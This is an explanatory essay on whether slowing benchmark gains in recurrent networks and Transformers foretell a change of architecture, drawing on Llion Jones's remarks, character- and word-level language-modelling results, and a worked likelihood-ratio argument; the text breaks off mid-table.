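# Whether small gains in a dominant AI architecture predict when a new one overtakes it

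## The claim that small gains come before a change of architecture

A neural network's architecture is the set of operations it applies to its input and the way those operations connect. At any time, most leading systems in a field share one architecture, the incumbent, and researchers propose others, the challengers, to replace it. The last complete replacement in language technology began in 2017. Until then, the leading programs for translation and text prediction used recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions. Nearly every large language model now uses some version of it.

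Researchers now publish many small improvements to the Transformer, as they did to recurrent networks before 2017, and some of them suspect from the resemblance that another replacement is near. If small gains do predict a replacement, ordinary benchmark results can provide early warning of one. This would be useful to chip designers, for example. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the time needed to design, fabricate and deploy a specialised AI chip at two to three years, long enough for the networks it was meant for to go out of fashion.

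### Jones's argument

Llion Jones, who wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with seven others, is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company he co-founded. He set out his view in October 2025 at the TED AI conference in San Francisco, where he said he was "absolutely sick" of Transformers, according to VentureBeat. He gave a fuller version a month later on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, in the episode *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* (2025).

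On the podcast, Jones recalled his favourite task before the Transformer, character-level language modelling, in which a network predicts the next character of a text. Whenever a new paper on the task appeared, he hurried to see how it had improved the result, and each time he found a slight modification of the same recurrent design, such as a moved gate, a different way of stacking the layers, or different starting weights. An improvement from 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character (lower is better) was enough for a publication. Then he joined a team that trained very deep Transformers on the same task, and they "immediately got something like 1.1". Colleagues politely suggested that he had mixed up his units, but he had not. The research on recurrent variants, which he calls very good, was "suddenly made completely redundant". He sees today's papers on where to put a normalisation layer in a Transformer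 as the same kind of work, and thinks the researchers may be wasting their time as the earlier ones did.

Jones tells the same story without the figures in his conference talk, *How Competition Is Stifling AI Breakthroughs*. He describes researchers before 2017 as "always permutating the current architecture" and asks how long they would have gone on doing so if they had known what was coming. He worries that the field is in that position again, and that "there might be a breakthrough just around the corner".

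This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a change of architecture makes earlier refinements worthless, the second is that the field explores too little, and the third, the only forecast, is that a successor to the Transformer may be close.

The claim about wasted work is only partly right, and Jones himself wondered on stage whether "a bit pointless" was too harsh. The Transformer's designers took several components from earlier research, including residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output), layer normalisation, dropout and, most importantly, attention. By 2017, as Vaswani and colleagues noted, attention was already an integral part of strong sequence models, nearly always alongside a recurrent network. One modification to recurrent networks thus became the main component of their replacement, while a great many others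 led nowhere. A reader of the literature in 2016 would have had to work out which was which. Whether old refinements proved useful also has no bearing on when the next change comes.

The claim that the field explores too little is a judgement about how researchers should divide their time. Jones borrows the terms from search algorithms, which trade off exploration (trying new kinds of solution) against exploitation (improving the best one found so far). His evidence concerns incentives. Investors want returns, academics need publications, and anyone doing standard research has to assume that three or four other groups are working on the same idea. All of this could be true whether a successor arrives next year, from the few people already looking, or in twenty years, since a long search is also a reason to put more people on it. Jones asks only for a shift in the balance, and he expects work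 on the Transformer to remain valuable for years.

The forecast is the weakest part of the argument as he states it. He says that a breakthrough "might" be around the corner and, on the podcast, that one will occur "at some point", but he gives no date or probability. His company's latest statement is no more definite. Announcing a research group to look for alternatives, Sakana AI (2026) wrote that it would be "surprising if there were no more major breakthroughs left". Someone could agree with that and still expect the Transformer to last until 2040. The company exists partly to find a successor, so its confidence that one exists should not count for much as independent evidence.

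Jones also gives two reasons to expect a long wait. He told the conference that the Transformer is so good it has stopped people from looking for something better. And in *I Invented the Transformer. Now I'm Replacing It* he says that researchers have already published architectures that work better than Transformers, but not by enough to make the industry switch from models it knows how to train, adjust and run. To get adopted, a new architecture has to be "obviously crushingly better". Both points seem right, and both weigh against treating today's small gains as a sign that the Transformer will soon be replaced.

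### How recurrent networks and Transformers process text

A network predicting the word after "house" in "The keys to the house were heavy" needs a plural verb, because the subject is "keys". The nearest noun, "house", is singular, so the network needs information from three words before "house".

A simple recurrent network holds its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. At each word it computes a new state from the old one and from the numbers *x* that represent the current word:

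*h*ₜ = tanh(*W h*ₜ₋₁ + *U x*ₜ + *b*)

Training sets the matrices *W* and *U* and the vector *b*, and the function tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1. The network updates the state at each word of "The keys to the house". Whatever it recorded about the plural "keys" has to last through three more updates, each of which mixes new information into the same limited space. This is easy enough over three words but hard to learn over a hundred, because the correction signal that training sends backwards through the same chain of multiplications tends to shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

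The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent design that dominated language work before the Transformer, adds a second memory *c* and controls it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ

Here *g* is the new material, *f* (the forget gate) sets how much of the old memory stays, and *i* (the input gate) sets how much of the new material enters. A third gate controls how much of the memory the rest of the network can use. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0, the memory that the subject is plural stays unchanged through the words "to the house". If *f* is 0.9 instead, 73 per cent of it is left after three words and almost none after a hundred. Many of the modifications that Jones remembers changed the arrangement of these gates. Some used fewer gates, some put them in other places, and some put them between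 the layers of a stack as well as along the text.

Attention does without the chain. From the numbers at each position the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To predict the word after "house", it multiplies the query at "house" with the key at every position so far, which gives one relevance score per word. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and then takes the average of the values with those weights. If training has gone well, "keys" receives a large weight and its plural reaches the prediction in a single step. It would do so just as directly from five hundred words back. For all positions together Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as

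Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* stack up the queries, keys and values, *d*ₖ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. The division by √*d*ₖ stops long vectors from producing scores so large that training stalls. A Transformer runs several such operations side by side in each layer (eight in the original), follows them with a small ordinary network at every position, and repeats the arrangement layer upon layer. Since a weighted average takes no account of word order, the designers add numbers that encode each word's place in the sequence. They also block every position from drawing on later ones, or the network could simply copy the word it is meant to predict.

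The difference matters most in training. A training text is complete from the start, so a Transformer can work on the predictions after "The", after "keys", after "to" and so on all at once. A recurrent network cannot compute its state at "house" before it has computed the state at "the", and so on back to the beginning. A passage of 1,000 characters means 1,000 steps in strict order, and the processors that train neural networks are fast because they do thousands of multiplications simultaneously. Engineers can feed in many passages side by side to keep the hardware busy, but memory limits how far that goes, and long passages run into the limit first. (When a Transformer writes new text it too has to produce one word after another. The advantage is in training.)

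Vaswani and colleagues compared recurrent and attention layers on a sequence of *n* items, each represented by *d* numbers. A recurrent layer needs a number of consecutive steps that grows with *n*, while an attention layer needs a constant number. The total arithmetic grows as *n* × *d*² for recurrence and as *n*² × *d* for attention, so attention needs less arithmetic when *n* is smaller than *d*. At *d* = 512 and 50 items, roughly the length of a sentence to be translated, the expression for attention is about a tenth of the one for recurrence. At 100,000 items it is almost 200 times as large, and most later challengers have tried to improve on attention for long sequences like these.

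In a talk excerpted in *Lessons from Llion Jones*, Jones recalls that the team deliberately designed the Transformer to run as fast as possible on the hardware of the time. Nobody could have seen this in the error rates of recurrent networks. Someone trying to predict the Transformer would have done better to study processors, and how poorly recurrent networks used them, than to study an improvement in error from 1.25 to 1.24.

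### Bits per character and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next character. Its error at each point is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the character that actually comes next. A probability of ½ gives an error of one bit, ¼ gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. Bits per character is the average of this error over a test text. The name comes from data compression, where the same figure is the average number of bits that an ideal coding scheme based on the model would need to store each character. A model that assigned equal probability to 26 letters and a space would score 4.75.

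Some researchers use natural logarithms and report the error in nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so an error of 1.1 nats is about 1.59 bits, which is a poor result. People visited Jones's desk because a mix-up of units was a likelier explanation for his figure than the largest improvement anyone had seen in years.

For models that predict whole words, the usual measure is perplexity, which is two to the power of the average bits per word. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Both measures depend only on the probabilities a model assigns, so they apply to any next-word predictor, whatever its architecture, as Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* points out. An LSTM and a Transformer can therefore be compared on the same scale.

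The choice of scale affects how small a gain looks. The middle column of the table below shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right characters. The last column converts each result to word-level perplexity, assuming six characters per word, including the space.

| Bits per character | Average probability of the right character | Equivalent perplexity per word |
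|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 42.0% | 181 |
| 1.24 | 42.3% | 174 |
| 1.10 | 46.7% | 97 |

The step from 1.25 to 1.24 is small in bits, but it lowers perplexity by 4 per cent, and few people would call that stagnation if it happened several times a year. The step from 1.24 to 1.10 is large on any of these scales, and 14 times as large as the first in bits. A claim that gains have become small can be checked only if it names the measure and the period.

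Text is also partly unpredictable, even to a perfect reader, so no model can reach zero bits per character. Gains on a fixed test must therefore shrink as models approach the limit, whatever that limit is. An architecture that stays dominant long enough will show shrinking gains on an old benchmark whether or not another architecture is about to replace it.

### What would make a plateau a warning

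Call a period in which the incumbent's gains on a stated measure shrink towards zero a plateau. Overtaking means that a challenger passes the incumbent, either by a first clear win on a benchmark or by adoption in most leading systems. A plateau is evidence of a coming overtaking only if plateaus are more common shortly before overtakings than at other times. The likelihood ratio states the comparison as one number:

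likelihood ratio = P(plateau, given an overtaking soon after) / P(plateau, given no overtaking soon after)

By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who sees a plateau should multiply the odds of an overtaking by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Estimating the ratio takes four counts. Suppose that someone examined 100 five-year stretches in the histories of various incumbents, noted at the start of each whether a plateau was under way, and then looked up what happened. The numbers here are invented:

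| | Plateau at the start | No plateau at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking within five years | 8 | 2 |
| No overtaking within five years | 72 | 18 |

A plateau came before eight of the ten overtakings, but there was also a plateau in 72 of the 90 stretches without an overtaking. Both shares are 80 per cent, so the ratio between them is 1. Of the 80 plateaus, eight were followed by an overtaking, or 10 per cent, which is the same as the rate for all stretches together. If the two numbers in the lower row were swapped, so that only 18 of the 90 stretches without an overtaking had a plateau, the ratio would rise to 4 and the chance of an overtaking after a plateau would rise to 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent. The upper row would not change, so the difference in how well a plateau predicts an overtaking comes entirely from how often plateaus occur without one.

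Jones's story belongs in the upper row, as does any list of technologies that stagnated before something better came along. People compile such lists by starting from the successful challenger and looking back, so they find only cases in which an overtaking took place. The lower row consists of incumbents that remained dominant through years of small gains, and challengers that won a comparison or two and then received little attention. People rarely give conference talks about a year in which recurrent networks improved by a hundredth of a bit and nothing replaced them. Yet researchers have been making small modifications to the Transformer for most of its existence, and each year they did so without a successor emerging belongs in the lower row.

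Hindsight also distorts the columns. Next to a drop of 0.14 bits, every earlier step of 0.01 looks like a plateau, but readers in 2016 had not seen the larger drop. Recurrent networks had brought large advances in translation and speech recognition, and Jones remembers people feeling confident that they had found the technology and only needed to perfect it. A fair test has to use a threshold for a plateau that is based only on results available at the time. It also has to fix the benchmark in advance, because a field with twenty benchmarks will usually have one where progress has stalled, and someone who knows what happened next will pick it.

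Even today, it is not obvious which column applies. Tweaks to the Transformer may each bring little while the systems built on it keep improving fast, because companies also make them larger and train them on more data. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Jones describes how a new design shows better accuracy, and then OpenAI beats it with a Transformer ten times bigger. There may be a plateau today in the gains from changing the architecture at a fixed size, but there is none in what the best systems can do.

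The true ratio might still exceed 1, because researchers who get little from an incumbent may look elsewhere, and an incumbent that has stopped improving is easier to overtake. But a challenger's arrival may instead depend on something unrelated to the incumbent's progress, such as a new generation of processors, and then the incumbent's rate of improvement would not help predict the date. Judging which effect is stronger requires historical evidence, but dominant architectures have changed only a few times, so any ratio estimated from those changes will be rough.

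### First win and general adoption

When one architecture overtakes another depends on which event one counts, and the possible events can be years apart. The Transformer first beat earlier models on a benchmark in the paper that introduced it. On a standard English-to-German test, Vaswani and colleagues reported a score of 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. The best earlier score, from several models combined, was 26.4.

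Some of the best figures on adoption come from Google's data centres. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the use of the company's AI chips by type of network at four dates, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* adds a figure for 2026. Training means building a model, and inference means running a finished one.

| Date | Use of the chips | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
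|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Inference | 29% | none |
| April 2019 | Training and inference | 21% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Inference | 29% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 2% | 57% |
| 2026 | Training | not given | 74% |

The rows mix training with inference and different generations of chip, so they do not form a proper time series. A company also trains new models well before it retires the old ones from its products, so a shift will appear earlier in the training rows. Still, in February 2020, more than two years after the Transformer's win in translation, recurrent networks used as large a share of the inference chips at the company that had invented the Transformer as they had in 2016. By October 2022 they had almost vanished from training. The overtaking therefore happened in 2017, around 2019, or some time after early 2020, depending on the event and the type of use. A forecaster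 who predicted in 2016 that recurrent networks would be overtaken within three years would be right by the first date and arguably wrong by the others.

A plateau counts as a warning only if it appears before the challenger's first win. For the Transformer, that means in results from early 2017 or before. Once a challenger has clearly won, researchers move to it, and the old architecture stops improving because hardly anyone is working on it. A flat curve for recurrent networks in 2019 would therefore be a consequence of the overtaking.

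## Character-level language models, 2013 to 2019

The published results confirm the figures in Jones's story, but also show that recurrent networks were improving faster and had more room left to improve than the story suggests. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018), which Jones co-wrote, reported the Transformer scores he recalls.

### Two benchmarks from Wikipedia

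The dataset enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of the English Wikipedia as of March 2006. Marcus Hutter, Jim Bowery and Matt Mahoney chose it for the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress it into the smallest possible file, counting the size of the compression program. It uses 205 different byte values and includes page markup, web addresses and passages in other alphabets. The other dataset, text8, is 100 million characters of Wikipedia text with that material removed. It contains only the 26 lowercase letters and the space, and digits are spelled out, so "20" becomes "two zero".

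Researchers train on the first 90 million characters of each dataset, tune their settings on the next 5 million and test on the last 5 million. *Gated Feedback Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used this split for enwik8, and later papers mostly kept to it. A letter in a non-Latin script takes several bytes, so enwik8 scores are strictly bits per byte, although most papers call them bits per character.

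### The results in order

In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2013) trained a stack of seven LSTM layers on enwik8 and reached 1.67. Most of the later recurrent results come from a comparison in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, which Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016) made for their own variant, the mLSTM. The *language modeling* leaderboard adds a result from March 2018.

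| Date | Model | Weights (millions) | enwik8 | text8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Stacked LSTM | 21 | 1.67 | – |
| March 2016 | Batch-normalised LSTM | not given | – | 1.36 |
| July 2016 | Recurrent memory array | not given | 1.40 | – |
| August 2016 | Feedback LSTM | not given | 1.37 | – |
| September 2016 | Hierarchical multiscale LSTM | 35 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| 2016–2017 | Recurrent highway network | 46 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
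| May 2017 | Fast-slow LSTM | 47 | 1.25 | – |
| October 2017 | mLSTM | 46 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| March 2018 | AWD-LSTM | 47 | 1.23 | – |
| August 2018 | Transformer, 12 layers | 44 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| August 2018 | Transformer, 64 layers | 235 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Graves trained on 96 million bytes and reported his score on the remaining 4 million, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. Some teams improved their scores in later revisions of their papers, so a few of the dates may be several months too early.

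Jones's step from 1.25 to 1.24 matches the enwik8 results of the fast-slow LSTM and the mLSTM, and his "something like 1.1" matches those of the two Transformers. He also describes the papers fairly. The recurrent highway network adds up to ten processing steps between characters, the fast-slow LSTM also takes several steps per character, and the mLSTM uses a different transition from old state to new for each possible character.

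But the 0.01 gain he remembers is among the smallest in the table. Between July 2016 and May 2017, the successive gains on enwik8 were 0.03, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. The gain he remembers was probably closer to 0.005, since the leaderboard gives the fast-slow LSTM's score as 1.245. Krause and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2016, but the 1.24 comes from a revision of 12 October 2017, four months after the Transformer appeared.

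Much of the progress came from larger models and better protection against overfitting. With 20 million weights and little protection except stopping training early, the mLSTM scored 1.40. Krause and colleagues brought a slightly larger version to 1.28, mainly through variational dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the text. Doubling the number of weights brought the score to 1.24. In an earlier experiment with equal training, the mLSTM had beaten a stacked LSTM by 1.42 to 1.53. The architecture thus accounted for a gain of about 0.11, and the other changes for about 0.16. Attributing the whole series of gains to new recurrent designs would overestimate what those designs could achieve.

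### How the 64-layer Transformer became trainable

Getting this result with deep Transformers cannot have been quite as easy as Jones's word "immediately" suggests, because Al-Rfou and colleagues found in their first experiments that networks of more than ten layers learned slowly and predicted poorly. They solved this with auxiliary losses. A loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and an auxiliary loss is the error on an extra prediction used only to train the network.

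Al-Rfou and colleagues added three kinds of extra prediction to training. The network's basic task was to read 512 characters and predict the next one. First, it also had to predict the next character at every position in the passage, which gave it 512 predictions per passage to learn from instead of one. Second, intermediate layers made predictions too, so a layer near the bottom received corrections directly, not only through the sixty layers above. These predictions counted for less as training went on. The lowest layers stopped predicting first, and by the halfway point only the top layer still did. Third, each position also had to predict the character after next, at half weight.

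The team tested how much each of these mattered by removing one at a time and scoring the model on the tuning portion of text8, where the complete model scored 1.062. Without the predictions at every position it scored 2.482, far worse than any network in the table. Part of that gap arose because the model saw the same number of passages but learned from only one prediction in each. Recurrent networks normally predict at every position too, so this was hardly an advantage specific to the Transformer. Removing the intermediate predictions raised the error to 1.158, and removing the prediction of the character after next raised it only to 1.068.

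The 0.096 lost by removing the intermediate predictions matters more. The complete model did about 0.07 worse on the test portion than on the tuning portion. If the same gap held without intermediate predictions, the model would have scored about 1.23 on the test, worse than the 12-layer model's 1.18 and only slightly better than the recurrent networks' 1.27. The team did not retune the settings after each removal, which probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the most impressive figures in Jones's story seem to depend on a training technique as well as on the new architecture.

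Attention worked as its designers intended. Al-Rfou and colleagues planted an invented name, "zjakdmu bmijwxn", in a passage and repeated it 434 characters later. The model failed to predict the first letter of the repeat, but then easily copied the rest of the first name. They also tested the large model with limited context. With 64 characters it scored 1.26 on text8, almost level with the best recurrent networks, and with 512 it scored 1.13, so nearly all of its lead came from text more than 64 characters back. Increasing the context to 1,024 characters brought no further improvement.

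### What a forecaster could have extrapolated in mid-2017

The 12-layer Transformer is the fair comparison for the mLSTM because the two are similar in size, with 44 and 46 million weights respectively. The test portion of enwik8 is 5 million bytes long. An ideal compressor based on the mLSTM would need 5,000,000 × 1.24 / 8 = 775,000 bytes to store it, and one based on the Transformer would need 693,750. A gain of 0.01 bits per byte saves 6,250 bytes, so the change of architecture saved as much as thirteen gains of the size that Jones remembers. The 64-layer Transformer, with five times as many weights, saved as much as another five such gains.

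Suppose a forecaster in June 2017 had the enwik8 scores to date, the best of which was 1.25, and wanted to predict when a model would reach 1.11. The best score in the table had fallen by 0.42 in the 45 months from August 2013 to May 2017. At that rate, it would reach 1.11 after another 15 months, in August 2018, the same month Al-Rfou and colleagues published that score. The match is partly luck, because Graves's network was small and his test was different. Extrapolating from only the last ten months, when the score fell from 1.40 to 1.25, gives early 2018.

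A more cautious forecaster would have noticed that the gains were slowing. The score fell by 0.08 in the two months to September 2016 and by 0.07 over the next eight months. If the gain had halved every eight months after that, all later gains would have added up to 0.07, and the score would never have fallen below 1.18.

These readings of the same few points are all defensible, but they put the date at early 2018, August 2018 or never. The straight lines were too optimistic for LSTMs without attention, which had reached only 1.23 by March 2018. The pessimistic curve was also wrong, since a variant in *Mogrifier LSTM*, by Gábor Melis and colleagues, scored 1.146 with 48 million weights in September 2019. More importantly, none of these calculations contains information about a different architecture. A forecaster using the long straight line would have been right about the score but would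 have expected a recurrent network to achieve it.

Enwik8 also showed no obvious plateau in June 2017, as the score had fallen by 0.15 in ten months. The case for a plateau is stronger on text8, where the score had moved only from 1.29 to 1.27 since September 2016. By March 2018 enwik8 looked flat too, with two gains of about 0.01 in ten months. This could count as a warning, but a late one, because the Transformer won on enwik8 five months later. The Transformer had already won in translation by then, which may itself have slowed work on recurrent networks.

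### Updating the weights during the test

The flat stretch disappears if one counts a result that Jones leaves out. In September 2017, *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues) reported a score of 1.08 with the same mLSTM that had scored 1.24. This was almost a year before the Transformer scored 1.11.

Dynamic evaluation keeps training a network during a test, when its weights would normally stay fixed. The network predicts a segment of 20 characters and is scored on it, and the program then uses the errors to adjust the weights slightly before the next segment. The program also pulls the weights back towards their original values, so that recent text counts for more than older text. If an article about Albania keeps using the same place names, the network soon gives them higher probabilities. On enwik8 the benefit appeared after a few hundred characters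 and was largest after two or three thousand. Adjusting only an added set of 250,000 weights, half a per cent of the total, gave most of the benefit, with a score of 1.13 bits per character.

In dynamic evaluation, the network learns from each test character only after its prediction of that character has been scored. Graves, who had used the method in 2013, considered it legitimate as long as the network sees the test data only once. He also thought it made for a fairer comparison with compression programs, which adapt to a file as they read it. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) matched the best neural result on enwik8, 1.32 bits per character, but reported that the best compressors were still ahead. Al-Rfou and colleagues list one from 2017, cmix, at 1.23, marginally better than the mLSTM with fixed weights. With dynamic evaluation, the mLSTM did much better than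 cmix, though compressors' scores usually cover the whole file rather than just the test portion.

Dynamic evaluation changes how a network is used, not its architecture, so a challenger can adopt it too. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Transformer-XL, a version of the Transformer from January 2019. Transformer-XL reads a text in segments and stores its layers' outputs for earlier segments so that later ones can attend to them. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) classes this link between segments as a recurrent mechanism, so a form of recurrence returned within two years of the original Transformer.

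| Model | Weights (millions) | Dataset | Fixed weights | Dynamic evaluation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked LSTM, 2013 | 21 | enwik8 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| mLSTM, 2017 | 46 | enwik8 | 1.24 | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| mLSTM, 2017 | 45 | text8 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | 277 | enwik8 | 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.053 |
| Transformer-XL, 2019 | 277 | text8 | 1.085 | 1.038 | 0.047 |

Better networks gained less from dynamic evaluation. Krause and colleagues inferred from this that Transformers capture more of the repetition in a text on their own, but still miss some of it. Attention and dynamic evaluation therefore serve partly the same purpose, and comparing an mLSTM that has neither with a Transformer that has only attention makes the architectures look further apart than they are when both use dynamic evaluation.

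Al-Rfou and colleagues did not use dynamic evaluation on their own models, so its effect on the 2018 comparison is hard to estimate. If it had improved their 12-layer Transformer by 0.05, as it did Transformer-XL, that model would have scored about 1.06 against the mLSTM's 1.08, and its lead would have shrunk from 0.13 to 0.02. The improvement might have been larger, because the 12-layer model could look back only 512 characters and so missed more of the repetition that dynamic evaluation can exploit. Melis and colleagues later found a similar effect on enwik8, where Transformer-XL led their Mogrifier LSTM by 0.09 at similar size, but the gap disappeared once both used dynamic evaluation. HyperAI's leaderboard *Language Modelling On Hutter Prize* lists the LSTM at 0.988 with 96 million weights, about the same score as a Transformer-XL almost three times its size achieved without dynamic evaluation.

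The Transformer overtook recurrent networks on enwik8 by a wide margin in August 2018 when both were tested with fixed weights. With dynamic evaluation allowed, only the 64-layer Transformer was ahead that month, by 0.02 bits per character and with five times as many weights. The first clear win was Transformer-XL's 0.99. Recurrent networks' progress with dynamic evaluation did not slow before either of these results. A forecaster could have seen this progress by mid-2017, because an earlier version of *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2017), presented at a workshop that spring, reported 1.19 with dynamic evaluation on the last 4 million characters of enwik8. Graves had reported 1.33 on a test of the same length.

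One good reason to prefer the scores with fixed weights is that adjusting weights means keeping a separate copy of them for every text a system is reading, which takes a lot of memory in a product with many users. Krause and colleagues devised their 250,000-weight version for this reason. But the Transformer's test scores also took a lot of computation, because it passed nothing on from one prediction to the next and had to process up to 512 characters afresh for each character it predicted. The technique of adjusting weights came from work on recurrent networks, but it remained useful with Transformers. *Mind the Gap* (2021) used it to keep a Transformer-XL up to date with newly published documents.

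### An LSTM with one attention head

Stephen Merity, who had worked on the AWD-LSTM, thought that the field had abandoned recurrent networks too quickly. In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) suggests that if the inventors of the Transformer had never published, researchers would have put their effort into something else, which would have flourished. He doubts that progress would have stopped until someone reinvented the Transformer.

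To make the point, he built the SHA-RNN, a stack of four LSTM layers with a single attention head. He trained it on one graphics processor in his flat, with very little tuning. It scored 1.076 on enwik8. Giving every layer its own head improved this only to 1.068 and more than doubled the training time.

| Model | Date | Weights (millions) | enwik8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | March 2018 | 47 | 1.232 |
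| Mogrifier LSTM | September 2019 | 48 | 1.146 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | August 2018 | 44 | 1.11 |
| SHA-RNN, one head | November 2019 | 52 | 1.076 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | January 2019 | 41 | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer, 12 layers | May 2019 | 39 | 1.02 |

All of these scores are with fixed weights. Merity's network beats the 2018 Transformer but has somewhat more weights. It loses by 0.016 and 0.056 to two smaller Transformers that came out before it did. At equal size, the Transformer had improved by 0.09 in the nine months to May 2019, so a recurrent network that caught up with the previous year's model was still falling behind. Merity could reply that he worked alone while many groups were improving Transformers. He also notes that nobody was maintaining fast code for new kinds of LSTM, because engineers and researchers both prioritize whatever has just succeeded. If so,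 an early lead tends to grow, and a modest initial advantage could have been enough to decide which architecture won.

His experiment probably does not vindicate recurrence, however. When he removed the attention head, the score worsened from 1.076 to 1.330. He did not retune the network afterward, so that difference overstates the head's contribution, but the version with attention still improves on the AWD-LSTM's 1.232 by 0.16. He also used a modified version of the Transformer's feed-forward layer, which makes the SHA-RNN a hybrid. Its results suggest that language models needed some attention, but perhaps much less than the Transformer has. In the alternative history he describes, researchers would probably have adopted attention too, in networks they still called recurrent.

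Merity's result weakens the idea that the small gains of 2017 and 2018 showed an architecture near its limit. LSTM scores had fallen slowly, from 1.25 to 1.24 to 1.23, and then one added component lowered them by more than the Transformer had. Merity asks what would have happened if someone had tried this two years earlier. Several groups had already added forms of attention to recurrent language models by 2017. If one of them had found his combination then, the score would have dropped from 1.24 to about 1.08 with fixed weights, and the same small gains would have preceded a large improvement to the LSTM.

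## Word-level language models and the gains that disappeared under equal tuning

Some of the gains that researchers credited to new recurrent designs before 2017 came from better training settings. The best evidence comes from the Penn Treebank, for years the standard test for models that predict whole words, where one team tuned an old design and a newer one with equal effort.

### The Penn Treebank record, 2014 to 2017

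The dataset is small, with 929,000 words for training, 73,000 for tuning and 82,000 for testing, and a vocabulary of 10,000. A large network can memorise much of a text that short, so results depend heavily on regularisation (methods that prevent overfitting). In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) got their best unregularised result, a perplexity of 114.5, from an LSTM with only 200 units per layer. They then used dropout (randomly switching parts off) on the connections between layers, but left the connections from one word to the next intact so that the network kept its memory of earlier words. This let them train 1,500 units per layer and lowered perplexity to 78.4.

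The later results come from comparisons in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, by Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017). A cell here is the formula that computes the new memory from the old memory and the current word.

| Date | Model | Weights (millions) | Test perplexity | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Large LSTM | 66 | 78.4 | Dropout between layers |
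| 2016 | Variational LSTM | 66 | 73.4 | Dropout along the text as well |
| 2016 | Pointer sentinel LSTM | 21 | 70.9 | Option to copy a recent word |
| 2016 | Tied variational LSTM | 51 | 68.5 | Same word vectors for input and output, altered loss |
| 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 23 | 65.4 | New cell |
| 2016 | NAS cell | 54 | 62.4 | New cell, designed by a program |
| July 2017 | Four-layer LSTM | 24 | 58.3 | Automatic tuning |
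| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24 | 57.3 | Regularisation and optimisation |
| November 2017 | AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 22 | 54.4 | New output layer |

The record fell by 24 points in three years, and new cells account for at most six of them. Even six overstates their contribution, because the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS cell both shared word vectors between input and output, as the best LSTM of 2016 did, and the RHN also used variational dropout. In 2017, two teams beat both new cells with LSTMs that had less than half as many weights as the larger NAS network.

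Merity and colleagues used a standard LSTM cell. Their main addition was setting randomly chosen recurrent weights to zero for a whole training pass. Without it, their network scored 68.9 instead of 57.3, about the same as the best LSTM of the year before. They also averaged the weights from the last part of training, and replacing this method with ordinary gradient descent made the score 6.4 points worse. Each of these training changes improved the score at least twice as much as the step from the tied LSTM to the RHN.

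### The LSTM and the highway network under equal tuning

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, July 2017) tested whether newer designs were better than the LSTM or had only been tuned more carefully. It compared LSTMs of one, two and four layers with an RHN that updates its memory five times per word. Each network had a budget of either 10 or 24 million weights.

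A program chose the learning rate, the strength of three or four kinds of dropout, the weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) and the division of the budget between word vectors and cell. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far to estimate the score for untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then trained networks with the settings that had the largest expected improvement, added the results and repeated the process. Tuning the four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials, whereas a grid with five values for each of its six main settings would have needed 15,625.

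The team ran the same comparison on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank with a vocabulary of over 30,000 words. These are the test perplexities:

| Network | Penn Treebank, 10 million weights | Penn Treebank, 24 million | WikiText-2, 10 million | WikiText-2, 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 layer | 59.6 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 65.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 60.8 | 59.6 | 70.7 | 65.9 |
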